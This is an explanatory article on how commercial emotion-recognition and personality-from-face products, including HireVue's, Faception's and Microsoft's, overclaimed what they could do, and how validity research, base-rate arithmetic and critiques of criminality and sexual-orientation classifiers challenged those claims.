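# How unvalidated capability claims in commercial AI were challenged and withdrawn

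## What would show that software can read emotion or character

HireVue, which sells video-interview software to employers, announced on 12 January 2021 that it had removed the analysis of applicants' faces from all its new assessments. The company said it did so because the analysis no longer added significant value (HireVue, 2021).

HireVue was one of many companies that, from the 2010s onwards, marketed software they said could infer emotion, personality, honesty or fitness for a job from a person's face and voice. Inferring emotion in this way is called emotion recognition. Many of the claims had little published evidence behind them, and researchers, advocacy groups and governments challenged them. Some sellers then dropped a feature or a claim, while others changed the wording or the list of customers. Judging the claims and the responses to them requires knowing what good evidence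 would look like, and most of the tools for that come from psychological testing.

### From a face to a decision

Most of these products work through a similar chain of steps. Take an applicant who answers set questions into a laptop camera at home.

1. The software finds the face in each frame. The seller needs to show that it does so equally well in poor light, behind glasses and across skin tones.
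2. It codes the movements of that face. The standard vocabulary is the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978 and which gives each visible movement a number: 4 for a lowered brow, 12 for lip corners pulled up. One such movement is an action unit, and the code carries no meaning beyond the movement itself. A seller can test this step by having trained people code the same footage.
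3. It maps the movements to a label such as "angry". Now the seller has to show that people who move their faces this way are angry, and that people who are not angry seldom do. Even the recipe varies. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the research on faces and emotion, set several published recipes for anger side by side. One consists of action units 4, 5, 7 and 23; another leaves out the tightened eyelids (7) and adds a raised chin and pressed lips (17 and 24).
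4. It turns labels into a score. Smiles might count towards "enthusiasm", along with pitch, speaking rate and choice of words. *AVI-Personality* (2026) lists features of this sort as the usual inputs in early research on predicting personality. The seller has to show that the score rises and falls with the trait.
5. Someone acts on the score. An employer who invites only the top fifth to a second interview needs to know that the top fifth would do this particular job better than the rest.

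Some systems merge the middle steps and learn to predict a trait directly from video. Others add a step, such as *EMMR* (2026), which infers emotion first and uses it to infer personality, so a mistake about the emotion can affect the personality score. Either way, success at one step is no evidence of success at the next. Software may code a lowered brow without error and still be wrong about anger, which is why Barrett and colleagues wrote that such technology "detects facial movements, not emotional expressions".

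### Constructs and ground truth

Conscientiousness, like anger or honesty, is a construct, something that a test's makers say it measures but that people can only infer from what they observe. According to EPIC (2021), a US privacy group that had filed a complaint against HireVue, the company claimed to measure "cognitive ability", "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes", none of which a camera records.

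In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) observed that people who build computer systems often confuse the construct they want to measure with what they actually measure. In one of their examples, American hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but the software predicted the cost of their care. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs because they had different access to care, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected for extra help were Black.

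Ground truth is the set of correct answers developers use to score a system. Software that reads number plates is easy to check against the plates themselves. For emotion, the ground truth is usually somebody's judgement. Labellers look at a photograph and pick a word from a short list, and the software learns to pick the same word.

Developers can train personality models on applicants' questionnaire answers about themselves or on observers' ratings of them. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues tried both in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, using three sets of mock interviews with 1,073 people in all. The models trained on interviewers' ratings held up in part, tracking related measures and predicting academic outcomes. There was little evidence that the models trained on self-reports were valid. The better models had therefore learned to predict how an interviewer would describe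 someone, which may be useful to an employer but is not a direct measure of the person's character.

Lie detection is even harder to validate, because liars have a reason to hide the truth. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) uses applicants' own questionnaire answers about how honestly they had presented themselves as its ground truth, so an applicant who lied in both the interview and the questionnaire would be labeled honest.

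### Why agreement with labellers is not accuracy

Suppose a seller reports that its emotion recognition software agrees with human labellers 95% of the time. The software imitates the labellers well, but this figure on its own doesn't show what anyone felt. If the labellers mistook a man's squint for anger, the software is scored as correct for calling him angry too, even though nobody checked what he felt. Barrett and colleagues hold that a perceiver recognises an emotion only if the other person is verifiably in that state. They advise readers of emotion research to replace the word "accuracy" with "agreement".

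More labellers do not cure the problem. Let each one rate the anger in a clip from 0 to 10, and write the rating of labeller *n* as

*r*ₙ = *a* + *b* + *e*ₙ

where *a* is the anger the person felt, *b* is an error that all the labellers share (taking scowls for anger, say) and *e*ₙ is the slip of that one labeller. Averaging many ratings shrinks the slips towards zero and leaves *a* + *b*. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate errors of the shared sort with height on dating websites, which men and women both overstate, men by more. Collecting another thousand profiles would give a more precise wrong answer.

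A seller could fairly object that this standard is nearly impossible to meet. Barrett and colleagues want evidence of a person's state that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but they concede that studies almost never provide it and that the question remains unresolved. They also offer an honest alternative, which is to describe a scowl as a scowl rather than as an emotion. A company that sold its product as a scowl detector would need to prove only the first two steps of the chain.

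### An invented example

In this invented example, a firm has 1,000 workers, 50 of whom are angry on a given afternoon. Its software detects every scowl without error and flags each scowling worker as angry. Of the angry workers, 30% scowl. So do 10% of the other 950, because they are concentrating or have the sun in their eyes.

| | Angry | Not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowling, so flagged | 15 | 95 | 110 |
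| Not scowling, not flagged | 35 | 855 | 890 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of 110 flags, 15 are right, or 14%. The same sum in symbols, where p(anger | scowl) is the probability that a scowling worker is angry:

p(anger | scowl) = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.015 / 0.110 ≈ 0.14

The software is right about 15 + 855 = 870 of the 1,000 workers. Its overall accuracy is therefore 87%, lower than the 95% that a program would score by never flagging anybody. Labellers who mistook every scowl for anger would nevertheless agree with the software about all 1,000 workers.

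A flagged worker is nearly three times as likely to be angry as a worker picked at random, and a large enough study would find the link well above chance. But a flag is still a poor reason for a manager to speak to a worker. For even half the flags to be right, no more than 15 of the 950 other workers (about 1.6%) could scowl.

The share of alerts that are correct depends as much on how common anger is as on the software. If developers tested the same program on 500 angry people and 500 others, it would raise 200 alerts, 150 of them correct, and the seller could report that 75% of its alerts were correct.

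### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if the same input gets about the same result each time. An applicant who gives the same answers on Monday and on Thursday should not fall from 80 to 40. Jacobs and Wallach cite the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teaching quality scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Consistency alone proves little, since a program that gave every applicant 50 would be perfectly consistent. (Barrett and colleagues use "reliability" differently, to mean the share of angry people who scowl.)

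Construct validity is evidence that a score measures the quality it is named after. For a conscientiousness score from video interviews, the seller could show that it tracks established tests of conscientiousness and does not track accent or camera quality. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and insist that it is always a matter of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) has since applied their scheme to language models that grade text.

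They also warn against checking a new measure against one that nobody has properly validated. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* runs that risk by checking applicants' questionnaire answers against personality scores that a program derived from their facial expressions. The check shows little if that program misreads faces.

Criterion validity is evidence that a score predicts an outcome that matters, such as an applicant's sales or supervisor ratings a year after hiring. Some disciplines count it as part of construct validity, but a score can predict an outcome without measuring the trait it is named after. For example, a "conscientiousness" score that actually measures fluency in English may predict the ratings of supervisors who favour fluent speakers.

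Developers ordinarily test a model by holding back some people's data during training and measuring how well the model predicts those people's labels. A good result shows that the model works on new people, but it is easily mistaken for criterion validity. If the labels were guesses about character, the model has learned to predict guesses. Showing that it predicts job performance requires data on job performance. Evidence for one use of a technology also doesn't automatically apply to another. *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools* (Tippins, Oswald and McPhail, 2021) argues that no technology is valid in general, because one format can measure many constructs and each needs evidence that it is relevant to the job.

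Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction from adding one more kind of data to what the employer already uses. If the words of an interview correlate at 0.30 with later performance, and words plus facial movements at 0.31 (invented figures again), the facial data add almost nothing. HireVue gave this kind of reason for its decision. Zuloaga (2021) wrote in *Industry leadership*, a post on the company's website, that its algorithms gained no significant predictive power from adding non-verbal data to language data.

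If facial analysis adds nothing to an analysis of a person's words, it isn't a useful addition, but that leaves open whether it ever measured a trait. The face score may predict performance a little by itself but overlap with what the words already predict, or it may never have measured anything.

### Kinds of overclaim and kinds of retreat

An overclaim is a statement that a system can do something when its maker lacks the evidence to show that it can. Some are plainly false because evidence contradicts them, as when a seller says its software works equally well on every skin tone but its own tests show otherwise.

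Other claims are unsupported, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are true. Tippins and colleagues found that the evidence behind sellers' claims of better prediction or less bias was often unavailable, and *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* likewise reports that little research has been published on automated interview scoring. A critic who calls a claim unsupported has less to prove than one who calls it false, since she need only ask for the study. Advertising law in the United States similarly requires sellers to have evidence for a factual claim before making it, a duty called substantiation.

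Other claims are true only under conditions the advertisement leaves out. "75% of our anger alerts are correct" would be true of the invented software in a test where half the people are angry. In the firm with 50 angry workers, 75% would be more than five times the real figure.

Sellers under pressure retreat in different ways, but only removing a feature or retracting a claim counts as withdrawal. When a company removes a feature, the software stops producing that output, but this may not apply to every customer. HireVue's announcement referred to new assessments and did not make clear what happened to those already in use.

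A company can more easily reword its claim, for example from "detects anger" to "measures engagement", without changing the code. But engagement is a separate construct, so the new claim needs its own evidence. A company can also sell only to buyers or for uses that it approves. This may prevent some harm, but the approved buyers still get the same output, supported by the same evidence.

Finally, a company may stop selling or updating a product, often without giving a reason. The company has not retracted its claim, however, and a successor can repeat it with no more evidence than before.

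## How emotion and personality reading became products, to 2018

The action units in Ekman and Friesen's Facial Action Coding System are based on the muscles of the face. The corrugator supercilii is mainly responsible for unit 4, the lowered brow, and the zygomaticus major for unit 12, the raised lip corners. Coders can therefore agree on which units a face shows even if they disagree completely about what the person is feeling.

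The idea that these movements reveal emotions comes from a separate theory, which Ekman also championed. It holds that certain emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, each have a characteristic expression that people everywhere share. As Barrett and colleagues describe the position, its supporters expect each expression to vary somewhat around a core pattern, and they attribute larger departures to something other than the emotion, such as manners or an effort to hide it. They still expect the core pattern to identify an emotion much as a fingerprint identifies a person. The research does not support so close a link, but the theory suited software developers very well.

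### Emotion labels as training data

To train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories), a developer needs thousands of labelled examples. The six-emotion theory supplied a short list of labels and described the facial expression for each. Developers could photograph people posing the expressions, or ask labellers to pick the word that matched each face. They could also start from images that researchers had already coded by action unit, such as the collection that Takeo Kanade, Jeffrey Cohn and Yingli Tian published in 2000, and use published rules to convert the codes into emotion labels.

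Each method built the theory into the ground-truth labels, so a test against those labels could not show whether the theory was wrong.

Microsoft sold the result as a cloud service. A customer's program sent in a photograph and got back a set of scores, so an app maker could add emotion recognition without hiring a psychologist. Barrett and colleagues quote Microsoft's 2018 website, which listed anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise. Microsoft said these "are understood to be cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". The list is the theory's six emotions plus contempt and "neutral", and the passage offers no evidence beyond the theory itself. None of the labels covered facial movements with other causes, such as squinting into the sun. Microsoft later retreated from the feature. Amazon also offered emotion labels,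 through its Rekognition service.

Affectiva, a Boston company, sold emotion analysis to advertisers who wanted to measure viewers' responses. According to Undark's *Facing Facts* (2017), it claimed to discern a person's "moment-by-moment emotional state" from facial expressions. Its chief executive, Rana el Kaliouby, said that the company trained its software on people from many countries and compared each person with others from the same country. She also said that her team had examined the software to find out what it was responding to. These were sensible precautions. The training and comparisons might prevent errors caused by national differences in expression, and the examination might reveal that the software was responding to something irrelevant, such as glasses. But neither precaution shows that viewers felt the emotions the software attributed to them.

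### From passing feelings to fixed character

Faception, an Israeli start-up, claimed to read innate personality from the structure of a face, which Affectiva did not. Shai Gilboa, Itzik Wilf and chief profiler David Gavriel founded the company in 2014, according to Globes' *Israeli co Faception claims it can spot terrorists* (2016). By May 2016 the company said it had built 15 classifiers, and Gilboa said they were 80% accurate. The company said it could identify extroverts, geniuses, great poker players, paedophiles and terrorists, among others.

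"Our personality is determined by our DNA and reflected in our face," Faception's Gilboa said in The Washington Post's *Terrorist or pedophile?* (2016). The company also said it had signed a contract with a homeland security agency. In November 2018 Faception was still advertising a technology for "revealing their personality based only on their facial image", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Machine learning hucksters invent an AI racist uncle that predicts your personality* (2018).

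Faception offered little evidence for its claims. Gilboa cited trade secrets and would not tell Undark exactly how the algorithm worked or what data the company had trained it on. He supplied several studies of facial symmetry and personality, some about marketing, and another about where different personality types live. None of them tested Faception's claims. He also said that the system had "no measures of color or race", although a photograph of a face contains information about both.

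A buyer can learn almost nothing from the 80% figure without a description of the test. On a generous reading, the terrorist classifier flags 80% of terrorists and clears 80% of everyone else. If an airport used it to screen a hypothetical 100,000 passengers, 10 of them terrorists, it would flag 8 terrorists and 19,998 other passengers.

Video-interview companies brought this kind of scoring into hiring. HireVue's system analysed applicants' facial movements, voices and word choice, and ranked them by an "employability" score. By October 2019 more than 100 employers used it, according to the Washington Post. The linguist Mark Liberman discussed the Post's report in Language Log's *Lombroso and Lavater, reborn as fake AI*. He searched HireVue's website for signs that it had trained the system on interviews paired with later job performance, and found none. He guessed that the software imitated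 human evaluators.

### Criminals and other people

Two academic papers made such claims look more respectable. Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law told Undark that publication in respected journals might bolster Faception's claims. Faception was advertising its classifiers six months before the first of these papers appeared, so neither paper gave rise to the company's product, although *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) describes companies as adapting research of this kind into products such as Faception and HireVue.

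Two engineers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, released the first paper in November 2016. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) reprints it after a reply to their critics. They collected ID photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55. The photographs of the 1,126 non-criminals came from the web. Of the 730 photographs of men they counted as criminals, 330 came from published notices of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest in confidence. Wu and Zhang cropped the pictures to the face and upper neck, removed the colour and trained four classifiers. The best correctly classified 89.5% of the photographs held back for testing, whereas labelling every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time.

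Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington proposed a simpler explanation in Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*. People choose flattering pictures of themselves or their staff for websites, but police departments have no reason to choose flattering pictures. Wu and Zhang had found that the criminals' upper lips were more curved and that the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was smaller. A smile straightens the lip and widens that angle, so the software may have been detecting which men were smiling. Bergstrom and West also pointed out that courts decide convictions, so if courts are harsher on certain faces, a classifier could learn which faces courts tend to convict.

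Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiles, and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw the non-criminals as more relaxed rather than as smiling. This conceded much of the criticism, because a relaxed expression isn't part of the structure of a face either. In their own checks, accuracy fell to 48% when they assigned the labels at random, which is good evidence that the classifiers had not just memorised a small sample. But shuffling the labels also breaks any link between the label and the source of the photograph, so this check cannot rule out the source as the explanation. When they added enough visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras, the best classifier was still 77% accurate, but a difference in expression could also remain detectable through that noise.

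They did concede that they had not been able to control for the men's social and economic status, and they expected accuracy to drop if they did. They called treating convictions as ground truth "a serious oversight". They opposed any practical use of the method and calculated that, assuming a crime rate of 0.36% in China, a man the classifier flagged would have only a 4.4% chance of breaking the law.

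Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) later showed in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* how easily the source of a photograph can produce results like these. They trained a basic classifier to separate police mugshots from pictures in a standard research collection, using 1,721 of each, and it correctly classified 95.9% of the pictures they had held back. They then gave it 689 faces from another research collection, which they expected to include almost no convicted criminals, and it labelled 63% of them criminal. The classifier had learned to recognise the mugshot collection rather than criminality. Bowyer and colleagues suggested that a more convincing study would compare identical twins of whom only one had a criminal record.

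### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

The second paper, by Wang and Kosinski, appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2018, after a preprint had caused an outcry the previous September. The two Stanford researchers took more than 35,000 pictures from a dating site, all of white people in the United States who had stated whether they were looking for men or women. An existing face-recognition network turned each face into a list of numbers, and a statistical model used those numbers to predict whether the person was gay. The model was 81% accurate for men and 71% for women with one picture per person, and 91% and 83% with five.

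These figures describe how often the model correctly identifies the gay person when it compares one gay person with one straight person. In *Author Note*, a long reply to critics, Kosinski and Wang work through a harder case, a group of 1,000 men of whom 70 were gay. The 100 men the model rated most likely to be gay included 47 who were. That is far more than the 7 expected from a random draw, but the other 53 were straight.

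Critics again pointed to the photographs, since people choose dating pictures to attract a certain kind of partner. The differences Wang and Kosinski found included glasses, facial hair, eye make-up and baseball caps. According to Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation*, a reanalysis found that answers to a handful of yes/no questions about how people presented themselves predicted orientation almost as well as the software did.

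Kosinski and Wang answered that the model did about as well on Facebook pictures and that the outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men. They also argued that the network relied on fixed features, because it had originally learned to recognise the same person across different images. They listed two successful replications on independent data, including Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019). The replications are good evidence that the result was not a fluke, but they don't show where the signal comes from. The Facebook result doesn't show this either, because people choose those pictures too.

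How much this matters depends on the claim. Kosinski and Wang said they had meant to warn gay people about a threat to their privacy, and they are right that the threat would remain even if the software relied only on grooming and fashion. But they also claimed that fixed facial features carry much of the information, and they linked those features to hormone levels before birth. The photographs are a serious problem for this second claim, which a company needs if it says that DNA makes character visible in the face.

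### The charge of physiognomy

Physiognomy is the practice of judging character from the shape of the face and head. Cesare Lombroso, its best-known proponent in criminology, argued in the nineteenth century that some people were born criminals and could be identified by their features. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov traced this history and argued that machine-learning papers on criminality were reviving physiognomy with deeply flawed models.

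The history alone doesn't settle whether the new claims are false, as Kosinski and Wang were quick to observe. Physiognomists had terrible evidence, they wrote, but some of their beliefs might still be correct, and modern studies find that people guess traits from faces at better than chance. Alexander Todorov, a psychologist who studies first impressions, addressed that argument in Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* (2018). In one early study people guessed men's sexual orientation from dating photographs with 58% accuracy, where chance was 50%. When friends of the men had posted the pictures, accuracy was 52%. Guesses about wealth fell from 57% to 51.5% when researchers took the photographs under standard conditions. Todorov added that the distance of the camera and a slight tilt of the head change the apparent shape of a face, which weakens the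 argument from facial outlines. (He was on poorer ground in citing the clothes in Wu and Zhang's pictures, since they had cropped the clothes out.)

Wu and Zhang regretted using the word "physiognomy" and resented the suggestion of racism. They said they had only wanted to see whether a machine could learn the first impressions people form of strangers. But a study of first impressions would have used people's impressions as labels, and Wu and Zhang took their labels largely from police records. They also wrote in their abstract that the results "empirically establish the validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality".

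Some strong critics of reading criminality from faces still accepted reading emotion from them. In 2020, Bowyer and colleagues contrasted the criminality research with "sound" facial analysis. They counted emotion recognition as sound because, they argued, particular emotions have known facial configurations. This was also the premise behind Microsoft's service.

### Why buyers did not notice

Secrecy was part of the reason. A customer who cannot learn what data a company used cannot spot the sort of flaw that Bergstrom and West found in Wu and Zhang's paper. They found it from a description of the photographs, without examining the algorithm.

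Buyers also rarely found out when the software was wrong. If 60% of 1,000 applicants would do a job well and an employer hires the 100 with the highest scores, about 60 of those hired will do well even if the scores are random. The manager is fairly satisfied and does not learn that the 900 rejected applicants would have done just as well on average. To find out, she would have to hire some low scorers, or score everyone but ignore the scores when hiring. Errors are even harder for a security agency to notice, because terrorists are so rare that it could use a worthless classifier for years without learning that it had missed one.

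Demonstrations could be impressive. A customer trying out emotion recognition is likely to pull an angry face at the camera, and software trained on posed expressions should do well at naming it. Faception used an amateur poker tournament, comparing the players' photographs with those of professionals to predict the four best players. Two of the four were among the three finalists. Four random picks would do at least that well one time in three in a field of 10 players, and about one time in 70 in a field of 50. Even a one-in-70 result could be luck if a company publicised only its successes. If the professionals' pictures came from card rooms, the software could have been matching age, sex or sunglasses.

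HireVue's customer list also reassured some people that its system worked. In the comments under Liberman's post, one reader doubted that Hilton, Unilever and Goldman Sachs would pay for the system if it brought them no benefit. Another replied that the managers who bought it surely believed in it, but that this was not evidence. The system may have saved them a great deal of time whether or not its scores were valid.

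## What studies found about faces, emotion, personality and lying

Buyers seldom learned when the software was wrong, but psychologists had been testing the idea behind emotion recognition for decades. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on facial movements and emotion, according to *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, a press release from the review's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science.

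The five reviewers came from psychology, neuroscience and engineering and held differing theories of emotion. Two of them, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, had earlier run experiments of a kind the review criticises, in which they showed people posed scowls and treated these as expressions of anger. The review lists their own articles among its examples.

### What the 2019 review concluded

The reviewers asked how often angry people scowl (reliability), how rarely people scowl when they are not angry (specificity), and whether the answers held for other peoples, ages and settings (generalisability). They graded the evidence on a scale borrowed from researchers sympathetic to the theory of universal expressions. A rate of 70% to 90% counted as strong support, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

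These are their grades for some of the main kinds of evidence. In the last two rows, reliability means how consistently viewers label a scowl as anger.

| Kind of evidence | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous movements, adults in urban countries | Weak | Unknown |
| Posed expressions, adults in urban countries | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Spontaneous movements, adults in remote societies | Unknown | Unknown |
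| Movements of infants and toddlers | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Viewers choose a word from a short list, urban countries | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Viewers use their own words, urban countries | Weak to moderate | Weak |

In the hypothetical firm with 50 angry workers, most alerts were wrong because 10% of the workers who weren't angry also scowled. Most researchers never reported the equivalent figure for real people, though a seller needs it as much as the figures they did report.

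The theory had the most support when viewers had to choose from a short list of emotions. Someone who sees a scowl and can answer only "happy", "afraid", "surprised", "angry", "sad" or "disgusted" will probably pick "angry", because "puzzled" isn't an option. When experimenters supplied stories about determined or puzzled people, viewers readily applied those words to scowls. A short list can even produce agreement that an invented expression shows an invented emotion. Developers of emotion recognition systems often collect their ground truth in the same way, so high agreement among their labellers may be due in large part to the list.

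The results were also inconsistent across cultures. Between 1969 and 1975, researchers asked people in a few remote South Pacific communities to choose from short lists, and reported strong support for universal expressions. Studies since 2008 have covered more places with more open methods and found much weaker support. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, for example, interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face, which is supposed to show fear, as a threat to attack. Nobody had yet measured how people in such communities move their faces during real emotional events.

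Barrett and colleagues concluded that people scowl when angry, and smile when happy, more often than chance would predict. But the link is too weak to reliably tell what someone feels from their face. "It is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile," they wrote.

This verdict concerned inferring feelings from facial movements. Detecting the movements is a separate and easier task, although software is not entirely reliable at that either. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) had hoped to use existing algorithms to code the photographs for *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*. Their certified coders found that the algorithms systematically miscoded certain action units, so three experts coded the photographs by hand.

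### How often the predicted expression appears

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that people often feel an emotion without showing the predicted expression. They ran three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, on the six emotions of the classic theory. The complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time, and a complete or partial one did so 23% of the time. In studies that measured intensity, the correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the predicted expression was 0.30.

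Le Mau and colleagues summarise this evidence as 131 effect sizes from 76 studies with 4,487 participants, and report nearly the same results, 22% and 0.31.

A correlation of 0.30 is hard to picture. Suppose two people watch the same upsetting film, and suppose that emotion and expression both follow bell curves. The probability that the person with the stronger expression also reports the stronger emotion is

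½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

where *r* is the correlation. For *r* = 0.30 this comes to about 60%, and tossing a coin would give 50%.

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a comment on the meta-analysis, draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It points out that the association is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled results from social and personality psychology. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded studies comparing the same person at different times from their main analyses, and did not count studies of amusement as studies of happiness. Including these studies, it argues, would strengthen the association further.

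The comment is persuasive about the science. A correlation of 0.30 clearly shows that faces and emotions are related, and a theory of emotion has to account for that. But a company that labels one applicant "angry" is making a claim about one person, and being right six times in ten about which of two people feels an emotion more strongly is far too inaccurate to support that claim. Even a considerably larger correlation would leave many mistakes.

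The average also hides differences between emotions. Durán and Fernández-Dols found the closest match between emotion and expression for disgust and the loosest for surprise. This is a problem for software because surprise is one of the expressions it recognizes best when people act it out.

*Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* (Sato, Hyniewska and colleagues, 2019) used FaceReader, a commercial program made by the Dutch company Noldus, to analyze the expressions of 65 Japanese volunteers. When the volunteers copied photographs of the six classic expressions, FaceReader gave the intended emotion the highest score in all six cases. When they showed the face they would normally make in particular situations, such as smelling kitchen garbage or being alone at night when the lights go out, the intended emotion stood out clearly only for happiness and surprise. Faces meant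 to show anger did not score significantly higher on "angry" than on "neutral", and faces meant to show sadness did not score significantly higher on "sad" than on "neutral".

The developers had trained FaceReader's emotion classifier on a large collection of the classic expressions, so the volunteers who copied such pictures made the kind of expressions it was trained on. The situations were also an easy test, because Sato and colleagues named the emotion each time and let the volunteers practise in front of a screen, neither of which happens for an applicant at home.

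### What actors do with their faces

Le Mau and colleagues studied professional actors, whose job is to make emotions visible, because people in a laboratory may feel too little to show much and people filmed in public may hide what they feel.

They used 604 photographs from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. Schatz had given each actor a written scene to play. In one, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. A group of 839 people read the scenes without seeing the photographs and rated how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions. Le Mau and colleagues used these ratings to assign every scene to an emotion, which gave them 128 scenes of anger. Then they compared the action units in each photograph with the published recipes for that emotion, using the score

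*m* = 2 × (units in both) / (units in the photograph + units in the recipe)

which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Take the recipe for anger that consists of units 4, 5, 7 and 23. An actor who lowers the brow, tightens the eyelids and raises the chin (4, 7 and 17) shares two units with it. The score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4), or about 0.57.

The typical score, averaged over the 13 emotions, was 0.32, which is weak on the scale that Barrett and colleagues used. Fear (0.44), happiness (0.50) and surprise (0.44) reached the moderate range. Awe scored 0.63, but only two scenes had been assigned to it. More intense scenes did not bring out the classic faces more reliably, and they made specificity worse. On average, the share of matching poses that came from scenes of some other emotion rose from 58% to 77%. Le Mau and colleagues suggest that intense scenes may evoke several emotions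 at once.

The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenes, and about half of their scowls came in scenes of other emotions. Anger made up 21% of the scenes, so a scowl more than doubled the chance that a scene showed anger.

These figures also allow a rough check on the invented firm. If 30% of 128 anger scenes produced scowls, that is about 38 scowls, and the same number must have come from the other 476 scenes, or 8% of them. Now let anger be as rare as it was in the firm, at 5%:

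p(anger | scowl) = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16

A perfect scowl detector would be right about one time in six. The invented figures gave 14%.

This study has important limitations. It used actors' performances rather than real emotions, and still photographs leave out timing. A photographer choosing pictures for a book may well prefer unusual faces to obvious ones, which would lower the scores. Barrett worked on both this study and the review, so they aren't fully independent. Still, the actors' 30% is close to what the review found for people who were actually angry.

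Another part of the study is relevant to newer AI models that take in video, sound and text together. Le Mau and colleagues asked one group of people to judge the faces alone and another to judge each face next to its written scene. People who saw both relied mostly on the scene. Their judgements had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scene alone and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone.

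A model given a person's speech and surroundings as well as her face could therefore agree closely with human labellers while getting little information from the face. That might make a better product, but a high score on clips labelled by onlookers would show only that the model agreed with the onlookers. It would not show how much the face contributed. A proper test would compare the model's answers with people's own reports, then remove the face from the clips and measure how much worse the model did.

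### Whether richer expressions carry more information

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two colleagues replied to the 2019 review in the same issue of the journal, in *Mapping the Passions*. They thought the six classic faces captured only a fraction of what people express. They argued that people distinguish dozens of emotions, including embarrassment and triumph, and express them in blends that involve the voice and body as well as the face. On this view, testing six stock expressions could not establish what faces can reveal in general.

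Even if a scowl is a poor sign of anger, some subtler combination of facial movements might be a better one, so the logic of the 2019 reply is sound. But researchers still had to find that combination and test it against people's feelings, and the reply was largely a plan for doing so with large datasets and machine learning.

Cowen and his collaborators went on to collect the datasets. In one project, whose abstract Bownds (2020) reproduced on his blog, they used neural networks to look for 16 types of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each type was associated with particular settings, such as weddings, fireworks or sporting contests, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. This is strong evidence that people's expressions follow similar patterns in many countries. It is much weaker evidence of what people feel, because the researchers compared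 faces with settings, and a wedding guest who is bored may still smile for the camera.

In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) came closer to the test that was needed. They showed people 2,185 short videos chosen to be moving, funny or disgusting, recorded 45,231 reactions by webcam, and asked viewers which of 34 emotions they had felt. Human raters and a neural network described the expressions in each recording. A statistical model then used these descriptions to predict how people had felt about each video.

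Predictions based on the averaged faces of many viewers correlated with the average reported feeling at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, after adjusting for the limited number of viewers. When the researchers combined all countries, the correlation passed 0.9 for amusement, disgust, joy and surprise. With a recording of only one viewer, the correlation was 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan.

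The gap arises because people react so differently to the same video. One American's recording captured 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average American reaction. If *s* is the share captured by one recording, the share captured by the average of *N* recordings is

*N* × *s* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *s*)

For *s* = 0.145, averaging over ten viewers captures 63%, and averaging over fifty captures 89%. An advertiser who wants to know whether a commercial is funny can recruit fifty viewers, but an employer assessing an applicant has only that one person to film. Filming her for longer would average out some passing movements, but not a habitual frown.

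The researchers got the 0.26 by comparing each prediction with other viewers' reports, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicted the feelings of the person on camera. In a separate analysis, they found that a person's face did carry information about that person's own experience, and that about 70% of what expressions explained was particular to the individual. But they could not tell how consistently people reported their feelings, so they left open how accurately a face reveals one person's experience.

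A model trained on Americans did not work on Japanese faces, with a correlation of 0.01, but the correlation rose to 0.67 when Cowen and colleagues rescaled the intensity of expressions within each country. Japanese viewers had apparently made similar expressions less intensely. This supports the idea that expressions have much the same meaning in both countries, though the Japanese sample had only 61 people. However, a company that used a good American model abroad could get worthless scores until it had collected enough local data to rescale them. Individuals also differ in expressiveness, and a single interview provides little data for rescaling.

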